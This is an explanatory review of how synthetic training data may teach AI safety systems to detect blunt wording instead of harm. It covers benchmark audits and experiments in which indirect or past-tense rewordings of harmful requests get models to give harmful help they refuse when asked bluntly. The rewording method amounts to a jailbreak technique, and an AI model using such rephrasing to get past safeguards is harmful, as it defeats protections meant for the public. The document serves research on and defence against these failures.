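# Stylistic Artifacts of Synthetic Harmful Prompts and Shortcut Learning in Safety Training

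## How safety training data is made, and what a shortcut is

Companies train AI chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Language models now write a large share of the training examples, because real harmful requests are scarce and human writers are slow and expensive. Model-written requests tend to state their aim openly, use clean prose, and resemble one another. A chatbot trained on them might therefore learn to recognise the writing style instead of the harm. It would then answer harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style and refuse harmless ones that sound like its training examples. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of learned rule a shortcut.

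Two kinds of system learn from such examples. The first is the assistant, a chat model that developers train to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety training teaches it which requests to refuse and how. In the simplest form, developers collect requests, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the model's internal weights to make that response more probable. For a harmful request, the desired response is a refusal. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) builds a set of this kind with two harmless requests for every harmful one, and draws each refusal at random from 20 stock sentences such as "I can't assist with that." The set contains no explanation of why a request should be refused, so training strengthens whatever features separate the refused requests from the answered ones.

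A guard is a separate classifier that labels a request or a response as harmful or harmless, usually so that a service can block the harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained one on more than 1.19 million examples, some from human annotators and some synthetic (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and outputs one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. The team also uses the guard to score an assistant's answers during the assistant's training, so a blind spot in the guard could pass into the assistant.

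### From a list of harms to a training set

Published pipelines differ in scale but follow much the same order, and developers begin by writing down what counts as harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an open guard model of the same name, uses 13 kinds of harm under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), with narrow topics such as body shaming listed by hand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses a "constitution" of plain-language rules that, for example, forbid purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry. These lists describe only content, and no requests have been written yet, so there is no style for a label to be associated with at this stage.

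Synthetic prompts get their style when a language model writes requests for each entry. Rao and colleagues give GPT-4 the topic, its category and a description, with the instruction to "Generate 3 diverse requests that should be refused by a language model." They also ask for specific and realistic wording. These instructions still favour openly harmful requests, since a request whose aim a reader could miss would not clearly meet them. The Qwen Team also requires the generating model to use keywords, such as "bomb", "TNT", "C4" and "black powder" for explosives. The keywords are meant to vary the vocabulary, but they also fill the unsafe examples with words that someone hiding their intent might avoid.

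Other developers put more effort into variety. Sharma and colleagues generate their requests with a model not trained to refuse, then multiply them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's refusals). In *SingGuard-NSFA*, the SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026) spreads the writing over 74 open models and balances the second round so that no single model's habits dominate.

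In the next step, filtering, Rao and colleagues estimate how many three-word sequences two requests have in common and drop near-copies above an overlap of 0.5. This catches repeated wording but can miss requests built from the same template. For example, two fifteen-word requests that open with the same five words and then ask about different crimes share three of 23 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.13, so both stay in the set.

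Some filters check labels instead. The SingGuard Team discards any example that a second model labels differently from what the generator intended, and later repeats the check with a larger model. This makes the labels more reliable, but it is most likely to remove harmful requests whose harm a model fails to detect. Many of those will be indirect, so the remaining set probably over-represents blunt requests. The team's benchmark takes its labels from a majority vote of seven models. An indirect harmful request that most of the seven misclassify can therefore enter the test labelled "harmless", and a guard that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

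To add responses and labels, Rao and colleagues submit each synthetic request to a range of models, with an added sentence telling the model either to refuse or to comply, and use GPT-4 to check the results. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's judgements of whether a request was harmful agreed with the human vote 92% of the time. Refusals also introduce a cue in the responses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited this dataset and found that no refusal of a harmful request is labelled "harmful", so any refusal phrase in the dataset always predicts "harmless".

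Harmless requests often come from a different source than harmful ones, and this is where style can become most closely tied to the label. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) builds guards for two internal services at JPMorgan Chase. For one of them, it combines 500 harmless queries from the service's logs with 500 unsafe queries generated by a model. A guard could therefore score perfectly on this set just by detecting machine-written prose. To reduce this risk, a second model repeatedly tries to tell the synthetic queries from the real ones, and the pipeline rewrites the generator's instructions to make that harder. The test set contains only real queries with human labels, 467 safe and 114 unsafe, so detecting machine-written prose would not help there. The validation set has the same mixture as the training data, so it could not reveal whether a guard relied on this shortcut.

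Larger and more carefully built datasets can have a milder form of the same problem. The standalone requests in Rao and colleagues' training data include 10,451 harmful and 3,086 harmless plain requests from their synthetic pipeline, and 2,130 harmful and 7,361 harmless requests from earlier human-written datasets. The plain synthetic requests are therefore harmful 77% of the time, and the human-written ones 22% of the time. A model could use authorship alone as a clue to whether a request is harmful, though the disguised, jailbreak-style requests in the same data are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless.

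Developers usually address this risk with hard negatives, which are harmless training examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The Qwen Team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the word "make" does not predict the label, although "bomb" still can. In the pipeline that *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes for a guard in commercial use, the harmful and harmless examples share a topic and surface features and differ only in the underlying request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares 248 harmless requests built around the trigger phrases of the harmful set with a generic collection of about 22,000. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including homonyms, satire and historical discussion. Its pipeline keeps only the prompts that the target model answers properly, which can remove those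 it refuses because of their wording.

All these additions are harmless requests that look dangerous. Harmful requests that look innocent are harder to find. Jailbreak techniques supply disguised harmful requests, but role-play and elaborate framing also have a recognisable style, which differs from that of someone who asks an ordinary question without mentioning the purpose.

### Annotation artifacts and the idea of a shortcut

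Style also predicted labels in older datasets written by people. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true, or must be false given another sentence, the premise. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Workers tended to use negation in contradictions and purpose clauses in sentences that might be true, and some of these habits may have come from the worked example in their instructions. Three strong inference models scored above 92% on the items this classifier got right, and between 69% and 73% on the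 rest. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, later grouped this and similar failures under the name "shortcut learning". One of their examples is a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but relied partly on a metal token that identified the hospital.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from it. The definition carries over to safety data with three symbols. Let H be harm: 1 if the request is harmful, 0 if not. Let Y be the label in the training set, and suppose the labels are right, so that Y = H throughout. Let S be a surface cue, meaning a feature of wording that could change without changing what the user asks for. The cue here is explicitness, or how openly a request states its aim, with S =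 1 for a blunt request and S = 0 for an indirect one. A rule that reads only S is a shortcut when two things hold:

- P_train(S ≠ Y) is small, so the rule does well on the training set and on any held-out test from the same pipeline.
- P_use(S ≠ H) is large, so the rule does badly on the requests that the system meets once people use it.

The second condition matters as much as the first, because bluntness would be a crude but usable detector if harmful requests in use were as blunt as the ones in training. The rule fails because of a distribution shift, a difference between the text a model learned from and the text it receives later. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a system flags. For this rule, it equals P_use(S = 1 | H = 1), the share of harmful requests in use that are blunt. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the system flags, equals P_use(S =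 1 | H = 0).

Some invented counts make this concrete. Suppose a training set of 1,000 requests looks like this:

| | Blunt | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 |

A rule that labels every blunt request harmful, and every other request harmless, correctly classifies 475 of 500 harmful requests and 475 of 500 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 95%. A fresh test set from the same pipeline would give about the same figure. But if four in five people who want harmful help asked for it indirectly, the rule would flag only the blunt fifth of harmful requests. Its recall would fall from 95% to 20%, and it would miss 800 of every 1,000 harmful requests.

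Overall accuracy would barely reflect this failure. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and 5% of the harmless ones are blunt, as before, the shortcut catches 20 harmful requests and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones, yet it classifies 9,425 of the 10,000 correctly, or 94%. A rule that detected harm itself, and was right 93% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, would catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones. Its accuracy would still be lower than the shortcut's on both the original test and the live traffic, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the shortcut, even though it catches far fewer harmful requests.

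Adding hard negatives to the same table changes only the blunt column. If the developer adds 475 blunt harmless requests, that column holds 475 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so bluntness is no longer a reliable sign of harm. That should reduce over-refusal, the refusing or flagging of harmless requests. The indirect column still holds 25 harmful and 475 harmless requests, so indirect phrasing remains a 95% reliable sign that a request is harmless, and only the same 25 examples train the model to look for harm there.

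### Why training may settle on the style

Training provides information about H only through Y. If S and H coincided completely, nothing in the data would distinguish them, and the outcome would depend on which was easier for the model to learn. When they nearly coincide, the data favour H only weakly. The usual penalty in classifier training, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gives each label 50% has a penalty of 0.69 per example. One that uses only bluntness in the invented set, with 95% confidence, has an average penalty of 0.20. Style alone therefore achieves about 71% of the possible improvement, and learning about harm can add only the remainder. A large model can also reduce the remaining penalty by memorising the 50 exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages networks to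 stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the standard optimisation methods favour simple functions anyway.

How much this applies to safety training is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Geirhos and colleagues drew most of their examples from image recognition. A language model has already processed an enormous amount of text about crime, weapons and cruelty before safety training, so it may learn to detect harm about as easily as bluntness. It can also use both features, relying on style only where the harm is unclear.

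Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned classifiers learn their rule from the examples rather than from their instructions. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model on synthetic conversations labeled for cyber harm. The model kept flagging cyber harm when a new instruction asked only whether the user was French. They relate this to shortcut learning, but the model had learned a rule about harm, so the result is not evidence that it had learned to detect wording instead.

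### Four separate claims

Arguments about synthetic safety data tend to run four claims together, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

1. Synthetic prompts differ from real ones. A comparison of texts can establish this without training or testing any model. The comparison has to hold the subject fixed, since requests about different harms will differ in wording whoever wrote them.

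2. Models learn the difference. A cue can predict the label 95% of the time and still have no influence on what a model does. To find out, researchers have to change the wording while the intent stays put, or look inside the model. One tool is a wording ladder, a single request written at several levels of explicitness, such as the three-level one in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026).

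3. Learning the difference causes failures. An assistant that answers an indirect harmful request may have learned a shortcut, but it may also have lacked the knowledge to see the danger, or its developers may have decided that a vague question deserves an answer. Only an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without the tie between style and label can separate these.

4. Machine authorship is to blame. The crowd workers behind SNLI were people, and their habits gave the labels away all the same. The split in the *Fence* data, synthetic on one side and real on the other, is a decision about where to get examples, and a company that hired people to write the unsafe half would face a version of the same problem. A fair test would keep the brief and the balance of the dataset as they are and change only the writer.

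## What model-written harmful requests look like beside real ones

Very little published work compares the wording of model-written harmful requests with that of harmful requests people sent to a chatbot on the same subjects, though this is the obvious way to check whether the two differ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real adversarial requests and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Researchers have instead audited safety benchmarks in isolation, compared them with everyday chatbot traffic, and compared synthetic with real queries on harmless subjects.

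### Who wrote the prompts

Repetition in a benchmark is evidence about synthetic text only if a model wrote the benchmark. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. People, usually the researchers who published the dataset, wrote 70 of them by hand. Another 26 expand human-written templates. One fills 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. Language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets contain prompts that users typed of their own accord.

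These figures describe what researchers publish, which may differ a good deal from what companies train on. Of the 144 datasets, 112 exist only for evaluation. Datasets also share wording, since 34 of the 59 released in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones.

The two benchmarks that come up most often in this literature are AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, whose standard set has 200. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, published the main audit of their wording and do not say who wrote either set. Their findings therefore count here as evidence about benchmark design, not about synthetic text. For other collections the record is clearer, though not always consistent:

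| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | According to |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | Mostly people | *AutoRed* (2025), a paper on generating attack prompts |
| BeaverTails-Evaluation (700) | People | *AutoRed* |
| SimpleSafetyTests | People | Röttger and colleagues |
| Harmful questions by Shaikh and colleagues (200) | GPT-3.5 | Röttger and colleagues |
| HarmfulQ (200) | People | *AutoRed* |

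The last two rows appear to describe the same 200 questions. If so, a list of human-written sets includes a synthetic one, and using that list to compare human and machine wording would give unreliable results.

Röttger and colleagues also note that the GPT-3.5 questions resemble SimpleSafetyTests. They don't measure the resemblance, but it makes sense. A researcher who writes a test question by hand wants any reader to agree that it is harmful, and so has reason to name the harm outright, as GPT-3.5 does.

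### Repeated phrases and near-duplicates in two benchmarks

Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench and HarmBench, removed common function words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "develop", and drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples. Many of the pairs and triples describe a crime or an intention to get away with it, such as "commit identity theft", "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter call these triggering cues and divide them into inherent cues, which are sinister by themselves, and contextual cues, such as "step-by-step instructions", which are sinister only next to a harmful aim.

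The word clouds show that the benchmarks are blunt and formulaic. Golchin and Wetter also say that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely write like this, but they don't compare the benchmarks with any real harmful requests. They take their picture of a real attack from the security literature, where attackers hide their aim and word their requests to get past a filter. That describes people who expect a filter, but someone who is careless, angry or in distress may well type a blunt request.

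In their second audit, they look for near-duplicates using an embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2), which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model produces one list for each word or word fragment, and they average these into a single list for the request. They then compare every pair of requests by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. A request is unique at a given threshold if its similarity to every other request in the dataset is below that threshold.

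At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench requests have a near-identical partner, and over 11% still do at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used as a baseline. The GSM8K samples match the size of each benchmark because a request in a larger set is more likely to have a close neighbour. For example, about 6% of GSM8K problems have a neighbour at 0.85 in a sample of 520, compared with 3.5% in a sample of 200.

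Golchin and Wetter call the baseline lenient, since nobody expects maths problems to be as varied as attacks. But it is also harsh, because a maths problem is usually a short story with its own people, objects and quantities, while a benchmark request is often one sentence with a stock opening, and shared openings raise similarity. They chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect. Everyday one-sentence instructions or real harmful requests would make a fairer comparison. The embedding also captures both wording and subject, so two requests about the same crime can count as duplicates even when they are worded quite differently.

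HarmBench is the more useful comparison because it has the same purpose as AdvBench and covers similar subjects. Only 16% of its requests have a neighbour at 0.85 similarity, and removing duplicates at 0.9 left all 200 of them but only 207 of AdvBench's 520. A dataset of harmful requests therefore need not be repetitive, and AdvBench's repetition comes from how its makers built it.

Repetition also makes a good score on AdvBench weaker evidence of safety. If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, Kaur puts that bound at 0.57%. If near-duplicates always succeed or fail together, AdvBench amounts to 207 tests, and the bound rises to 1.4%. This is the worst case, because a model can refuse one version of a request and answer a near-duplicate.

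### Benchmarks beside everyday traffic

Kaur comes closest to a direct comparison with real requests, measuring how similar AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are to 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity: TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, and the same embedding model as Golchin and Wetter. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embedding. Their average similarity to the real queries was about a third as much, at 0.057 and 0.055.

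Most of that gap could come from subject matter. Benchmark prompts are all about crime and abuse, while chatbot users ask about everything, so the benchmarks would cluster together even if they were worded exactly like ordinary users' prompts. Kaur claims only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, and points out that a good adversarial benchmark might be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks. Golchin and Wetter's standard assumes that real attacks differ from everyday prompts, so by that standard the distance would even count in the benchmarks' favour.

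Another of Kaur's results casts some doubt on the idea of a shared benchmark style. On two further measures of distance between sets of texts, AdvBench and HarmBench were roughly as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). A guard trained on prompts like those in one benchmark could face a distribution shift on the other, even before it is used on real queries.

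### Synthetic and real queries on harmless subjects

Outside safety, researchers can draw real queries from the search logs that companies and institutions keep. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) took 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia and had GPT-5.2 write 1,000 more from the encyclopedia's articles. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rewrote each synthetic query once as a keyword phrase and once as a conversational question.

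| | Real users | GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentence | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

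GPT-5.2 had real queries in its instructions as style examples but still wrote queries three times as long. This is partly because the instructions also required each query to make sense on its own and asked for set structures such as comparisons and lists.

A classifier could easily exploit differences of this size. A training set might take its harmful half from such a generator and its harmless half from a search log, the arrangement Lakara and colleagues started from for one of their JPMorgan guards. With the encyclopedia's figures, a rule that marked every query of 16 words or more as harmful would then be right 81% of the time.

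Instructing a model to rewrite the prompts as keywords removes the length cue. The keyword versions average 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real prompts, and the length rule would do slightly worse than chance on them. But nearly all of them are keyword phrases, while users sent keyword phrases, full questions, fragments and single words. A developer who checked only mean length would miss this difference.

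English search queries show the same tendency in length. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compares 51 human queries from a standard search test with 31 synthetic ones, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model, T5. Its word counts imply an average of about 5.8 words for the human queries and 8.6 for the synthetic ones. The paper also reports that people are more likely to begin a query with "what" (7.14% against 3.75%). However, those percentages count the word anywhere in a query and are shares of all words, so the longer synthetic queries lower the synthetic figure. Counted per query, "what" appears 0.41 times in the human queries (21 in 51) and 0.32 times in the synthetic ones (10 in 31), a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The gap is wider for "how", which appears 13 times in the human queries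 and three times in the synthetic ones, but the samples are just as small.

Synthetic text can, however, be more varied than real text in subject matter. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with questions that people gave in a survey, for a system that answers from a fixed set of documents. The real questions were terse and mostly about a few practical matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines, while the generated ones were spread over the whole collection. A system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

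The evidence from general prose is also mixed. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found that texts from four ChatGPT models differed from human texts on all six of their vocabulary measures, and that the newer models differed more. GPT-4.5 scored higher on lexical diversity than the older models, so these differences don't mean the models' vocabulary was narrow. A study of news texts summarised in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that human writing was more varied in grammar but less varied in vocabulary than the models' writing. If safety data follows this pattern, its prompts would resemble each other more in sentence structure than in wording, and filters that count shared three-word sequences, such as the one Rao and colleagues use, would catch little of that similarity.

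### When model-written prompts pass for real

Synthetic prompts can look real, though the evidence for this comes from political questions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared 120 sets of three prompts, matched within each set for topic, what the user wanted and political stance. One prompt came from real chat logs, one from a template with the topic slotted in, and one from Claude Opus 4.8. Three people ranked the prompts in each set by how likely it was that someone would really type them, with ties allowed. The real prompts had a mean rank of 1.25, the model's prompts 1.26 and the templated ones 1.53, where lower is more realistic.

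Unlike Kaur's comparison, this design holds the subject fixed. However, the judges agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A near-tie between real and synthetic prompts may partly mean that the judges could not tell them apart, and a classifier can pick up regularities that readers overlook. Three language models given the same task agreed much more (W = 0.65). They placed the templated prompts first far less often, in 15.5% of sets, compared with 45.0% for the model-written prompts and 39.5% for the real ones.

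Chalkidis then had two people read 150 prompts and identify the topic, the user's purpose and the stance. Agreement with the intended purpose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for model-written prompts and 0.49 for real ones. For stance it was 0.97 against 0.84. Some of this gap may come from the labels, because the real prompts had no recorded purpose, so a model assigned one and Chalkidis corrected its output. Still, the gap suggests that a synthetic prompt can look human and be easier to interpret than a human one. This matters for safety data because model-written requests may state their aim too openly. Agreement on topic was lower for model-written prompts (0.92 against 0.99), since the model sometimes wrote about "the war" without saying which one.

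The instructions probably explain much of this success. Chalkidis gave Claude 20 real prompts per topic as examples and told it to convey a position through assumptions built into the question, not through loaded vocabulary alone. Safety pipelines often ask for nearly the opposite, as the Qwen Team did when it required explicit keywords. So some of the bluntness of synthetic harmful requests may come from what developers ask for, and asking for indirect requests might reduce it. None of these studies asked a model for indirect harmful requests and compared the results with real ones.

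### Testing whether a word is tied to a label

A developer does not need real harmful requests to find out whether a training set has given its labels away. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that uses only the dataset. For each word or phrase, count the n examples that contain it and the share p̂ of them that carry a given label. Let p₀ be the share one would expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. Then

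z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

gives the distance between the observed and the expected share, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce.

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, and "step-by-step guide" appears in 80 prompts, 76 of which are harmful. The observed harmful share is 0.95 and the expected share is 0.5. The standard error is √(0.25/80), or about 0.056, so z = 0.45/0.056, or about 8.

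In a dataset with thousands of words, some will appear to be associated with a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words of SNLI, an inference dataset in which the crowd workers' wording revealed the labels, this gives a z threshold of about 5. At that threshold, if half of all prompts are harmful, a phrase that appears fewer than 25 times can never be flagged, even if every prompt containing it is harmful. A word that appears 2,000 times is flagged if 56% of its occurrences are in harmful prompts. The test therefore finds frequent words with a weak association as well as rare words with a strong one. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for one of the three labels were "for" and "to". On another dataset, *CKBP v2* (2023) reports 83 flagged words out of 3,852, after excluding words with fewer than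 20 occurrences.

Two features of safety data can mislead the test. First, the base rate is often far from one half, and a high base rate makes a given share less surprising. If 77% of the dataset were harmful, as among the plain synthetic requests that Rao and colleagues generated, the same 76 out of 80 would give a z of 3.8, below the threshold. Second, the formula treats every prompt as an independent draw, but near-duplicates are not independent. If the 80 prompts were 20 requests in four versions each, the evidence would be closer to that of 20 prompts, and z would fall from 8 to 4.

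Gardner and colleagues also show why a larger dataset does not help. They model a biased author as someone who draws balanced examples but, with probability r, discards a harmless example containing the phrase and draws again. As the dataset grows, the share of harmful examples among those containing the phrase approaches 1/(2 − r). If that share is 0.95, r is also about 0.95, so the author discards nearly every harmless example that contains the phrase. Collecting ten times as many prompts from the same author would not change the share, but it would raise z from 8 to about 25. The same reasoning applies to a language model that follows fixed instructions.

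A flagged word may not be a defect. Gardner and colleagues assume that in language understanding no single word should give information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. This is debatable for harm, since some words may appear mostly in harmful requests wherever people type them, and giving those words weight in a guard would not be a mistake. The test covers only the training data, so it cannot show whether the association between word and label holds once the guard is in use.

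The test also cannot show that any model relies on a flagged word. Gardner and colleagues examined this in a separate experiment, giving fine-tuned models single-word inputs and comparing high-z with low-z words. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the model's probability for the associated label by 7.9 to 14.7 points, depending on the label. With a different model on RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. A phrase with a z of 8 in a safety dataset may therefore have almost no effect on an assistant or guard trained on that dataset.

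## How assistants respond when only the wording changes

Researchers test whether wording affects an assistant by taking a request it refuses, rewording it without changing what it asks for, and sending both versions several times. If the assistant consistently refuses one version and sometimes answers the other, the wording made the difference. Because both versions ask for the same thing, differences in how dangerous the subjects are do not affect the comparison.

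This reasoning fails if the rewording also changes the request, which is hard to avoid. Here is a harmless request at three levels of explicitness:

- Blunt: "I don't want to go to my cousin's wedding. Write me an excuse."
- Direct: "Write a message declining an invitation to my cousin's wedding."
- Indirect: "What is a kind thing to write to a cousin whose wedding clashes with other plans?"

The same polite note would answer all three versions, but only the blunt one reveals that the sender wants an excuse. The indirect one mentions other plans that may not exist. A reader who disapproves of lying to relatives could reasonably object to the blunt version and help with the indirect one.

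A convincing experiment has to show that the versions of a prompt ask for the same thing in the same detail, and that they differ in explicitness as intended. Nothing else, such as length or a fictional setting, should explain a difference in the responses. The model should get the same number of tries at each version, and the grader should hold every answer to the same standard.

### A wording ladder for 647 harmful requests

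The fullest experiment of this kind is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, by Sripad Karne of Columbia University. Karne started with 714 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0, a dataset for guard models, and used three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version names it in neutral words, and the blunt version states it outright in charged language. Claude Opus 5 rated how openly each original stated its aim, kept the original as the version at that level, and wrote the other two.

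Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the explicitness of each version from 1 to 10 and judged whether an answer to the new version would satisfy the original request. A set of three versions passed only if the average score rose by at least two points at each step and both models confirmed the intent. Of the 647 sets that Karne kept, 242 needed more than one attempt. The average scores were 3.3 for indirect, 6.2 for direct and 9.1 for blunt versions.

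Karne dropped the other 67 requests. Claude refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly about biology, so the results provide little evidence about that kind of harm. Another 24 had direct and blunt versions that were only paraphrases of each other, seven could not be made blunter, and seven failed Karne's own blind ranking.

Two people checked 100 of the sets in shuffled order. One judged that the three versions made the same request in 97 sets, the other in all 100. They ranked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets. However, they reproduced the full order in only 38 and 33 sets, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. This was mostly because they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore fairly secure, but the contrast between direct and blunt depends largely on the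 judge models.

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Karne repeated the procedure with a second open model, Qwen3-32B.

| Requests answered, of 647 | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 340 (52.6%) | 71 (11.0%) | 12 (1.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 482 (74.5%) | 114 (17.6%) | 27 (4.2%) |

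Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests (9.3%) in their original wording. That rate depends heavily on the benchmark's writing style, since all but 14 of the originals were direct or blunt. With different wording, the model can look nearly safe or unsafe more than half the time on the same requests.

Comparisons between versions of the same request are just as lopsided. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and it also refused the direct version of 284 of these. The counts imply that Gemma answered the direct or blunt version but not the indirect one for only 16 requests. The pattern also holds across benchmarks and categories of harm. Gemma answered 49% to 57% of the indirect versions from each benchmark, and 37% (sexual content) to 69% (fraud) in each category.

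A request counts as answered if the model answers it at least once in eight tries, which is a lenient rule. A request that the model answers one time in twelve has an even chance of meeting it, so the 52.6% does not mean that a user who asks once will get help half the time. But the same rule applies at every level, so it cannot create the gap by itself.

Length doesn't explain the differences in answer rate well either. The indirect versions have a median of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words), the blunt versions 32, and the direct versions 20. If length mattered most, the direct versions, as the shortest, should have had the highest or lowest answer rate, but their rate falls between the other two.

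### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Karne tested whether the indirect versions were simply milder requests, which Gemma would have been right to answer, by grading each answer against the original request instead of the wording the model saw. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also judged a set of 200 answers, without knowing that the model might have seen a different wording. They were asked whether each answer gave the user what the original request asked for in usable form. One said yes to all 198 they rated, and the other to 194 of 200.

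So the answers would have helped someone with the original aim, but Gemma may not have been able to recognise that aim from the indirect version alone. The people who confirmed that the three versions made the same request saw all three together, including the blunt one, and the judge models saw the original next to each rewording. Someone who saw only the indirect version of the wedding example might not take the other plans as a pretext, as someone who had just read "Write me an excuse" would.

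Some of the indirect versions must have kept visible signs of harm. The four text guards that Karne tested received only the request, and they flagged between 15% and 59% of the indirect versions when set to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages. For the rest, part of Gemma's behaviour could be a defensible policy of giving users the benefit of the doubt. Human ratings of the indirect versions on their own would help separate that policy from a shortcut.

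Karne tested finished models and did not vary their safety training, so even a clear shortcut in Gemma could not be traced to synthetic training data.

### Earlier experiments with reworded requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had already found this effect in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark as questions about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any of them drew an unsafe reply. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based check judged the replies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

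| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B) | Past tense (rules) | Future tense (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |

R2D2 is a model trained specifically to resist an automated attack. Part of the increase for all the models comes from the 20 attempts, but GPT-4o gave an unsafe reply to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense attempt.

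The future-tense questions are a useful control because they are also unfamiliar rewordings of the same requests. They succeeded less often than past-tense questions on every model, which suggests that tense matters as well as novelty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons. Safety training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, which would make tense a learned surface cue. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the past as more benign because they classify them as historical. The second explanation is not really a shortcut, since people often ask about the past for harmless reasons. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and nobody checked whether the rewritten questions kept the original intent.

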